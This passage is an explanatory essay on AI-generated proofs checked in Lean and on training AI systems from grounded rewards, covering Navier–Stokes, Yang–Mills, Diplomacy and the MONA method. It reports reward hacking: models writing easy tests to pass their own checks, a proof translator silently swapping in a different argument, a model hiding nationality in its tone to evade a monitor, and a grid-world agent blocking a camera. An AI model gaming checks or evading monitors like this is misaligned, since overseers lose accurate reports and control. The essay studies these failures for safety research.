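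The proof describes a vortex that starts from rest and becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. Several terms in the equation grow without limit but nearly cancel, so the outside force stays smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D.

Readers of headlines about "solving Navier–Stokes" may infer more than that. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* points out that proving C or D is enough for the prize but does not cover every scenario. Statement A concerns a fluid with no outside force, so A and C could both be true. A fluid might break down under a carefully designed outside force but never without one. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

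### Who deserves the credit?

Both AI-assisted efforts on this problem relied on the work of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that blows up, but the outside force they needed was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his own time, found a way to use a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, and announced their result about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own.

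Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI found out about the progress he and Alpöge had made and adopted their approach. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this, saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). According to NPR, Buckmaster also claimed in a public statement that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. It says data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

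The dispute matters for both oversight and credit. If the main idea came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, much of the competence behind the proof was latent in human data. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet while they worked. The final step, from a rough force to a smooth one, was new for Navier–Stokes.

### Mathematicians trust the theorem but have learned little

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that "the community seems to have the consensus that it is correct". That consensus is based on the machine's check. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the physicist Gregory Eyink says he doubts anyone has completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with records up to 20 October,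 still calls it a "proposed resolution".

Few people claim to have understood the proof. Gómez-Serrano complains that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, and that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". James Maynard of Oxford has also found it very difficult to get any understanding from the proof. He is one of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, who signed a statement on the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. The statement describes solving problems as a tool for reaching "conceptual understanding and insight".

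People may still extract the proof's ideas, as Go players did with some of AlphaGo's, and Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. But any rewriting would start from the written paper, and a month after the announcement it turned out that Lean had not checked the paper's argument.

### Lean checked a different proof

On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. They start with a much simpler case, in which someone tries to show that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$ by arguing that it equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This is wrong, because at $x=0$ the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof, it produced a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted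 it. The theorem is true, but the argument the user wanted to check is still wrong.

An AI system that turns written proofs into Lean typically revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. This outcome check doesn't reward the system for keeping the original reasoning. If the written argument has a gap, a faithful translation will fail, so the system can succeed only by finding a way around the gap.

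In OpenAI's paper, one of the mismatches is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma takes a function $F$ on a plane that repeats in both directions, and finds the function $N^{-1}F$ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is $F$. It then bounds the first $m$ derivatives of this new function by derivatives of $F$:

$$\text{paper: }\lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m}\le C_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}},\qquad
\text{Lean: }\lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m}\le K_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+5}}.$$

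The norm $\lVert F\rVert_{C^r}$ is the largest value that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches. The paper requires four extra derivatives of $F$ and the Lean version requires five, so Lean verified a weaker result than the paper claims.

A mismatch does not make the written claim false, and this one can be checked by hand. $F$ is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the size of wave $k$ is at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Going from $F$ to $N^{-1}F$ multiplies the wave by at most a constant times $1+|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^m$. What remains is

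$$(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}\,(1+|k|)\,(1+|k|)^m=(1+|k|)^{-3}.$$

In two dimensions, the sum over all $k$ is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The paper's lemma therefore appears to be correct. The Lean proof establishes the same final theorem using a weaker bound.

The second, more fundamental mismatch is in how the two proofs bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The written proof cites a published theorem, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact instead and arrives at a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues say that neither bound can easily replace the other.

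These two examples cover a tiny part of a 166-page paper, and Bastounis and colleagues expressly do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The examples do show that a successful Lean check does not guarantee that every lemma in the paper is sound. The theorem still stands, because the kernel checked a complete proof of it. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The same article reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and the written proof, which mathematicians are trying to learn from, needs the same review as any other paper.

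### Could AI systems check the translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible mathematical text, whether each definition describes something that exists, and so whether the text can be translated faithfully at all. In their terms, this problem is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no program can answer in every case.

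This limit concerns the hardest cases in an infinite family of texts, much as the theorems about generalised chess concern the hardest positions on ever larger boards, so it has little bearing on whether a particular paper matches its Lean code. People have no known way around the limit either. When it is doubtful that an object exists, a translator, human or machine, can refuse to continue until the author proves that it does.

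Attempts to translate real texts give stronger evidence of a problem. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Besides checking that the code compiled, it used mainly AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta claimed in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had formal versions, but a user who went through them could not find one without a fatal mistake.

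AI did help with a narrower task. Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to the two suspect passages in OpenAI's paper and asked it to look for discrepancies. In each case it took a little over three minutes to identify the relevant lines of code and describe the difference, which the researchers then set out in detail. Because they had told the model where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation, the results don't show how many mismatches it would miss in the rest of the paper, or how often it would report one that isn't there.

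### Yang–Mills and the meaning of "exists"

OpenAI continued to publish results faster than people could absorb them. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. On 26 October the company announced three more major results. It released the model's output for two of them, on the geometry of rotating needles and on the speed limits of algorithms, but not for the third.

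The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. Another of the Clay Institute's problems is to prove that the theory exists, meaning that its equations define a consistent mathematical object, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence and made no claim about the mass gap. It gave a 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it private.

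In November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked that the code corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which they released later that month after criticism of the secrecy.

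Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that the statement proved is weaker than the announcement implied. One way to construct such a theory is to replace continuous space with a grid and make the grid progressively finer. A *compactness* argument can show that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, without showing what the limit is like. Similarly, knowing that the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1 guarantees that some of its terms settle towards a limit, but not which limit. Under the official description of the problem, existence by compactness does not count unless other arguments establish properties of the limit. A commenter on Woit's post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* cautions that the limit might be a theory in which particles do not interact.

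Woit argues that OpenAI has proved existence only in this excluded sense. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he denies that the company has solved half of the prize problem. He also rejects its claim to have constructed a "completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles, because the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that model.

Woit is a harsh critic of OpenAI, but the wording of the official description supports him, and anyone with the expertise can compare it with the Lean statement. Others rate the result more highly. Edward Witten, who helped write the description, told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". The two views are compatible, since a theorem can be important and still fall short of the prize problem. They disagree about the significance of the statement, which Lean cannot check.

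### Where people still have to judge

A Lean proof fits the decomposition assumption unusually well. It splits an argument too complex for anyone to grasp into steps small enough for a program to check every one. Like the tablebase for the 262-move chess win, the proof has far too many steps for a person to read, but a person who trusts the kernel can skip them and concentrate on the statement and its definitions.

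How much machine checking helps depends on how precisely people can state what they want. For Navier–Stokes, mathematicians had agreed on a precise statement 26 years earlier, so they could compare the Lean version with it. Yang–Mills was harder. The same reader of Woit's blog had never seen a standard list of properties that would persuade everyone that a construction is Yang–Mills theory. A request such as "design a transit system that serves the city well" is much further from a formal statement than either. Someone would have to decide what "well" means before any program could check a proof about it, and machine checking would not make that decision easier to oversee.

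Trusting a theorem with a Lean proof does not require the elicitation assumption, because the supervisor does not rely on the model's opinion of its own work. The assumption matters again when people want to know why the theorem is true. They then need the model to report its reasoning in terms they understand, and the written paper is such a report. ARC's distinction between a model's skill and an honest account of that skill applies here, because Lean gives ground-truth feedback on whether a proof works but none on whether the accompanying explanation is faithful. A developer who trained a model only to get proofs accepted would have no reason to expect its explanations to improve.

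OpenAI has said almost nothing about how it trained the model, beyond that training began on 28 August and was still going on when the proof appeared. It says the model is much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, but not what the training data were, how much reinforcement learning the model went through, or whether Lean supplied the rewards. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit asks mathematicians to require such details, along with the prompts, just as experimental scientists must describe their apparatus. Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model's skill came mostly from human mathematics or from its own verified attempts, so its results cannot show whether general systems are becoming competent in the way AlphaZero did.

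## Can general systems be trained on feedback as reliable as the rules of Go?

Most of the work people want from general systems will never be stated formally enough for a program like Lean to check. Those systems could still learn as AlphaGo Zero did if something else supplied feedback of similar quality.

### What Go supplies and other work lacks

Go gives a training algorithm four things:

- The rules are exact and complete, so a program always knows which moves are legal and what position each one leads to.
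- Practice is accurate and almost free. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself, and losing one harmed nobody.
- Every game ends with a clear winner.
- Winning is all that people want from a Go program, so any legal way of winning is acceptable.

The last condition is easy to overlook because Go meets it completely, but even some other games fall short of it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that winning is fairly well defined in the war game StarCraft, but people may also assume a limit on how many actions a player takes per minute. A program could ignore that limit and still win.

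| Field | Are the rules known? | Is practice cheap and accurate? | Is the result clear? | Does the result cover what people want? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | yes, a computer follows the code exactly | usually, on a test machine | yes, where there are tests | only as far as the tests go |
| Science | no, finding them is often the aim | only where a simulator is accurate | often, after an experiment | mostly, for a narrow question |
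| Business | laws and contracts, but not how people will react | no | yes, but profit can take years | no, since fraud can be profitable |
| Advice | no | no | seldom, since nobody sees where other advice would have led | no |

Feedback on software comes closest to the reliability of Go's rules, but a program can pass its tests without doing its job. Farquhar and colleagues describe code that recognises each expected test and returns the stored answer. They also imagine an agent that has to earn money using a computer and discovers that it can send out ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. The agent would receive a high reward because the profit would be real.

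Both are examples of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. This can't happen in Go as long as the program plays by the rules and winning is all that matters. In other domains, an overseer has to judge whether an unexpected strategy is a discovery like Move 37 or a loophole.

### Rewards from the world instead of from raters

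David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, who developed the kind of learning that TD-Gammon used, believe the world can supply enough reliable feedback. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they divide recent AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", programs such as AlphaZero discovered new knowledge for themselves, but only in closed problems with precisely defined rewards. In the "era of human data", language models became far more general but lost much of this ability. They expect an "era of experience" to combine generality with self-discovered knowledge, with agents that learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years.

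Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement. An expert who rates a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it measures how good the advice sounds. An agent trained on such ratings cannot discover better strategies that the expert undervalues. They also argue that an agent trained on the human reasoning of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, and an agent would have to do the same.

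Their alternative is a *grounded reward*, which comes from what happens after the agent acts. A health agent's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too: someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

No single measurement covers what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network choose and combine the measurements to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might compute a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then serves to adjust the network. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, which can be written as

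$$\max_{\phi}\ U(\pi_\phi),\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(g_t)\Big].$$

Here $g_t$ is the measurements at time $t$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward network with adjustable settings $\phi$. The agent learns the behaviour $\pi_\phi$ that earns the most reward under those settings. The outer level searches for settings that lead to behaviour that satisfies the user, with $U$ measuring the user's satisfaction. This way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

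Suppose the fitness agent learns that nagging the user into walking at midnight increases its reward. The step count rises, the user complains, and the reward network learns to give more weight to sleep. This works because the user notices the problem. If the agent instead recommended a diet that improved every measurement for a year but damaged the user's kidneys over ten, the user would be satisfied and the reward would not change. Feedback after the event is better informed than prejudgement, but people can still judge only the consequences they see. The proposal therefore moves the oversight problem to the outer level without removing it.

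Silver and Sutton acknowledge some of the risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also expect safety benefits. An agent could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. Real experiments take time, which may slow any rapid self-improvement. People could also correct a bad reward step by step, before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this correction to the way people set goals for one another, and concede that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

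### Byrnes's reply

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, more like MuZero than language models. But he strongly disagrees that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare.

The disagreement is mainly about correction by trial and error. Byrnes expects it to keep working for today's language models, and thinks companies will soon train out obvious lying and cheating. He also thinks it will eventually fail catastrophically. Most of a language model's tendencies come from human text, and reinforcement learning adjusts them. In the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, nearly all tendencies would come from the reward, so a flaw in the reward would matter much more.

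In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that programmers will have to write these agents' reward functions in code, where it is harder to say what they want than in ordinary language. An agent may also learn a goal that fits its past rewards but differs from the intended one in new situations. Byrnes thinks that using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems is unlikely to work for such agents, which would rule out much of decomposed oversight.

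One answer to Byrnes is that developers will have to solve reward hacking to build very capable agents, because an agent that fakes its results is useless. This is plausible for faults that customers notice. It is less reassuring about faults that nobody notices, and an agent that benefits from a fault has a reason to hide it. Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct the reward before the harm becomes serious, but this assumes that the agent doesn't prevent them. Byrnes doesn't think the problem is insoluble. He points out that the human brain seems to learn from fairly simple built-in rewards, and that people at least sometimes end up with good values. He wants researchers to work out how human social instincts produce this result, though he doesn't claim to have a complete plan.

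Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is putting an extreme form of the idea into practice. Its investor Sequoia Capital, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes the plan as reinforcement learning with "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system", whereas the essay allows for some human data. If the plan succeeded, it would produce a general system whose skills came from the same kind of source as AlphaZero's, which is the kind of system that the argument against the two oversight methods is about. An investor's page is evidence of what the company intends to do, but not of whether it will succeed.

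### Diplomacy shows that exact rules are not always enough

The board game Diplomacy has exact rules and a clear score and is easy to simulate, yet self-play without human data did not produce a program that plays well with people. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, stay where it is or support another unit, including another player's, so players need temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

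If nobody reaches 18 centres, each player's score is

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centres that player $i$ holds. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play from random weights. In a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical adjustment for luck. They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested one copy of a program against six copies of another. One opponent, SearchBot, was an earlier program that had learned from human games.

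| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA does very well when most of the players are DORAs, and every outsider does badly against them. But it scores below average among programs with human-like habits. It even does badly among DORAs from another training run, which suggests that each run produces its own conventions.

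For example, suppose two allies can attack a neighbour from the north or the south, and the attack works only if one moves and the other supports that move. One group of players may always attack from the north and another from the south, and neither has a reason to change. But a player who moves from one group to the other will keep supporting attacks that the new ally doesn't make.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent. Real programs only approximate this, as KataGo's weaknesses showed. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, an attacker trained against DORA beat it about 90% of the time. When players need to cooperate, the guarantee disappears even with unlimited computing power. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized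 Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Programs that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### How human games repaired the program

Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for moving too far from human play. They first trained a network to imitate people's moves, which gives a probability $\tau(a)$ for each action $a$. During self-play, each player maximises

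$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau).$$

Here $u$ is the expected score, $\pi$ is the player's own set of probabilities, and $\tau$ is the human set. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the estimated score of each action is $Q(a)$, the best $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but B has the better estimated score, 0.3 against 0.2. With $\lambda=0.1$, the player still picks A about 77% of the time. With $\lambda=0.01$, it picks B more than 99.9% of the time. During training, Diplodocus modeled players as a mixture of these types, some closer to human habits than others. To choose its own moves, it used a very small $\lambda$ for most of the game. It therefore modeled the other players as roughly human and looked for the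 strongest reply.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, one version of Diplodocus ranked first and another third. DORA ranked 32nd, with an average score of 13%. Three expert players, who did not know which program was which, each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is more convincing, because in a separate test among programs the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, and DORA scored 13%.

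That test also included a program that started from human games and then trained by self-play without the penalty. It scored only 15%, and its moves became less like people's as training went on. Starting from human games did not keep the program close to human conventions, and it needed continued pressure to stay there. Language models given a large amount of reinforcement learning after pretraining may drift in the same way. However, this version of Diplomacy is played without language, and a language model that talks to people during training would get some of this pressure from them.

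Silver and Sutton could reply that DORA failed because it practised only with itself. They compare their agents to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people. An agent that lived among people could learn their conventions in the same way. But people can't play millions of practice games, so such an agent would have to do without the fast simulation that made AlphaGo Zero possible.

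### Rewarding the answer or the steps

When a task has no complete score, a developer can reward the final result (*outcome supervision*) or each step along the way (*process supervision*). A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Outcome supervision would reward that method, but process supervision would catch the mistake.

Uesato and colleagues proposed training with step-by-step feedback in 2022, in work on mathematical word problems, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. The method is appealing for oversight because a person can judge a step without waiting for the final result.

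A 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that rewarding individual steps does not solve the problem by itself. They gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash programming problems stated in ordinary language. In the first step, Gemini wrote ten tests to define what the program should do. Another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. In the second step, Gemini wrote the program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

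With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its reward rose during training, but it performed badly on good tests that it had not written. An overseer who looked only at the reward would have thought it was becoming an excellent programmer. The experimenters had made this outcome more likely by leaving test coverage out of the ratings, and had told the model to start as a bad programmer so it had room to improve. But they had not told it to cheat, and the pattern appeared across ten training runs.

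The reward for the first step was legitimate because the tests were valid. But the step mainly helped the model by making the second step easier. A grader who checked each step separately, without asking what it was for, had no reason to object.

### MONA rewards steps before their results are known

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase all the rewards that follow it. MONA adjusts each step to increase only the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. For step $i$, the two methods maximise

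$$\text{ordinary: }\ r_i+\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j,\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: }\ r_i^{\text{now}}+r_i^{\text{approval}}.$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number up to 1, gives later rewards less weight. MONA leaves later rewards out entirely, so the agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer approves of each part.

Here is the test-writing task with invented numbers and no discount.

| Tests the model writes | Rating of the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
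|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they earn a reward of 1.9 rather than 1.4. Under MONA, both options earn 0.9, so the model has no reason to switch to easy tests. In the experiment, models trained with MONA earned less reward than those trained the ordinary way but wrote better programs, though both methods used the same ratings. The overseer did not need to know that easy tests were a problem.

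In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning didn't mention nationality, but it scored higher than it could have without using that information.

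The model had learned to pass on the information through its tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh woman's finances favourably but wrote that the English woman had "very little disposable income". Changing only the nationality on applications made the model's decisions much less accurate, so it must have been using nationality. The same change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without that information.

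Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can learn to get around a monitor, but one of their runs complicates that interpretation. In that run, they reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model should have benefited from mentioning nationality openly. It still conveyed nationality only through tone, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can create a hidden channel, but not that the monitor caused it.

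The third experiment was a small grid world in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 points per step, so blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in earned more than pushing in one box, unless it took at least 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. With MONA and accurate approval ratings, it pushed in a single box, as intended. When the ratings were less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it finished without blocking the camera.

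These experiments are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it targets, though the first two involve only two steps and the third is a toy problem. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, under MONA, an agent choosing a step has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing a program that detects its tests, and a model could also learn harmful habits from sources other than its rewards.

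### The price is that Move 37 may never be learned

MONA restricts an agent to plans whose merit the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues write that a move like Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it. How difficult would depend on the overseer, and an expert like Fan Hui might have given the move some credit. Agents trained with MONA could still become superhuman, because people can recognise many good plans they would not have thought of.

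In Go, using MONA would reduce performance for no benefit, since the score already covers everything that matters. In a task with an incomplete score, MONA would block both discoveries and loopholes whenever the overseer could not see why they would help. Silver and Sutton call the limit set by human prejudgement an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. MONA is designed to keep much of that limit because the limit also blocks some harmful strategies that nobody would have noticed.

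An overseer could raise the ceiling by consulting better predictors, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But this has some of the same problems as outcome rewards. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden clue about nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the step without knowing why it worked.

Approval based on a simulation of the rest of the task can fail too. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and using that decision to rate the rewritten application. The agent learned to influence the copy through its tone, just as it would influence its own next decision, and the reward hacking returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

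Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking before it does serious harm. They think it would be useful where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to find them all. Developers would also have to keep each step small enough that a person can evaluate it and it cannot do great damage. Nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.
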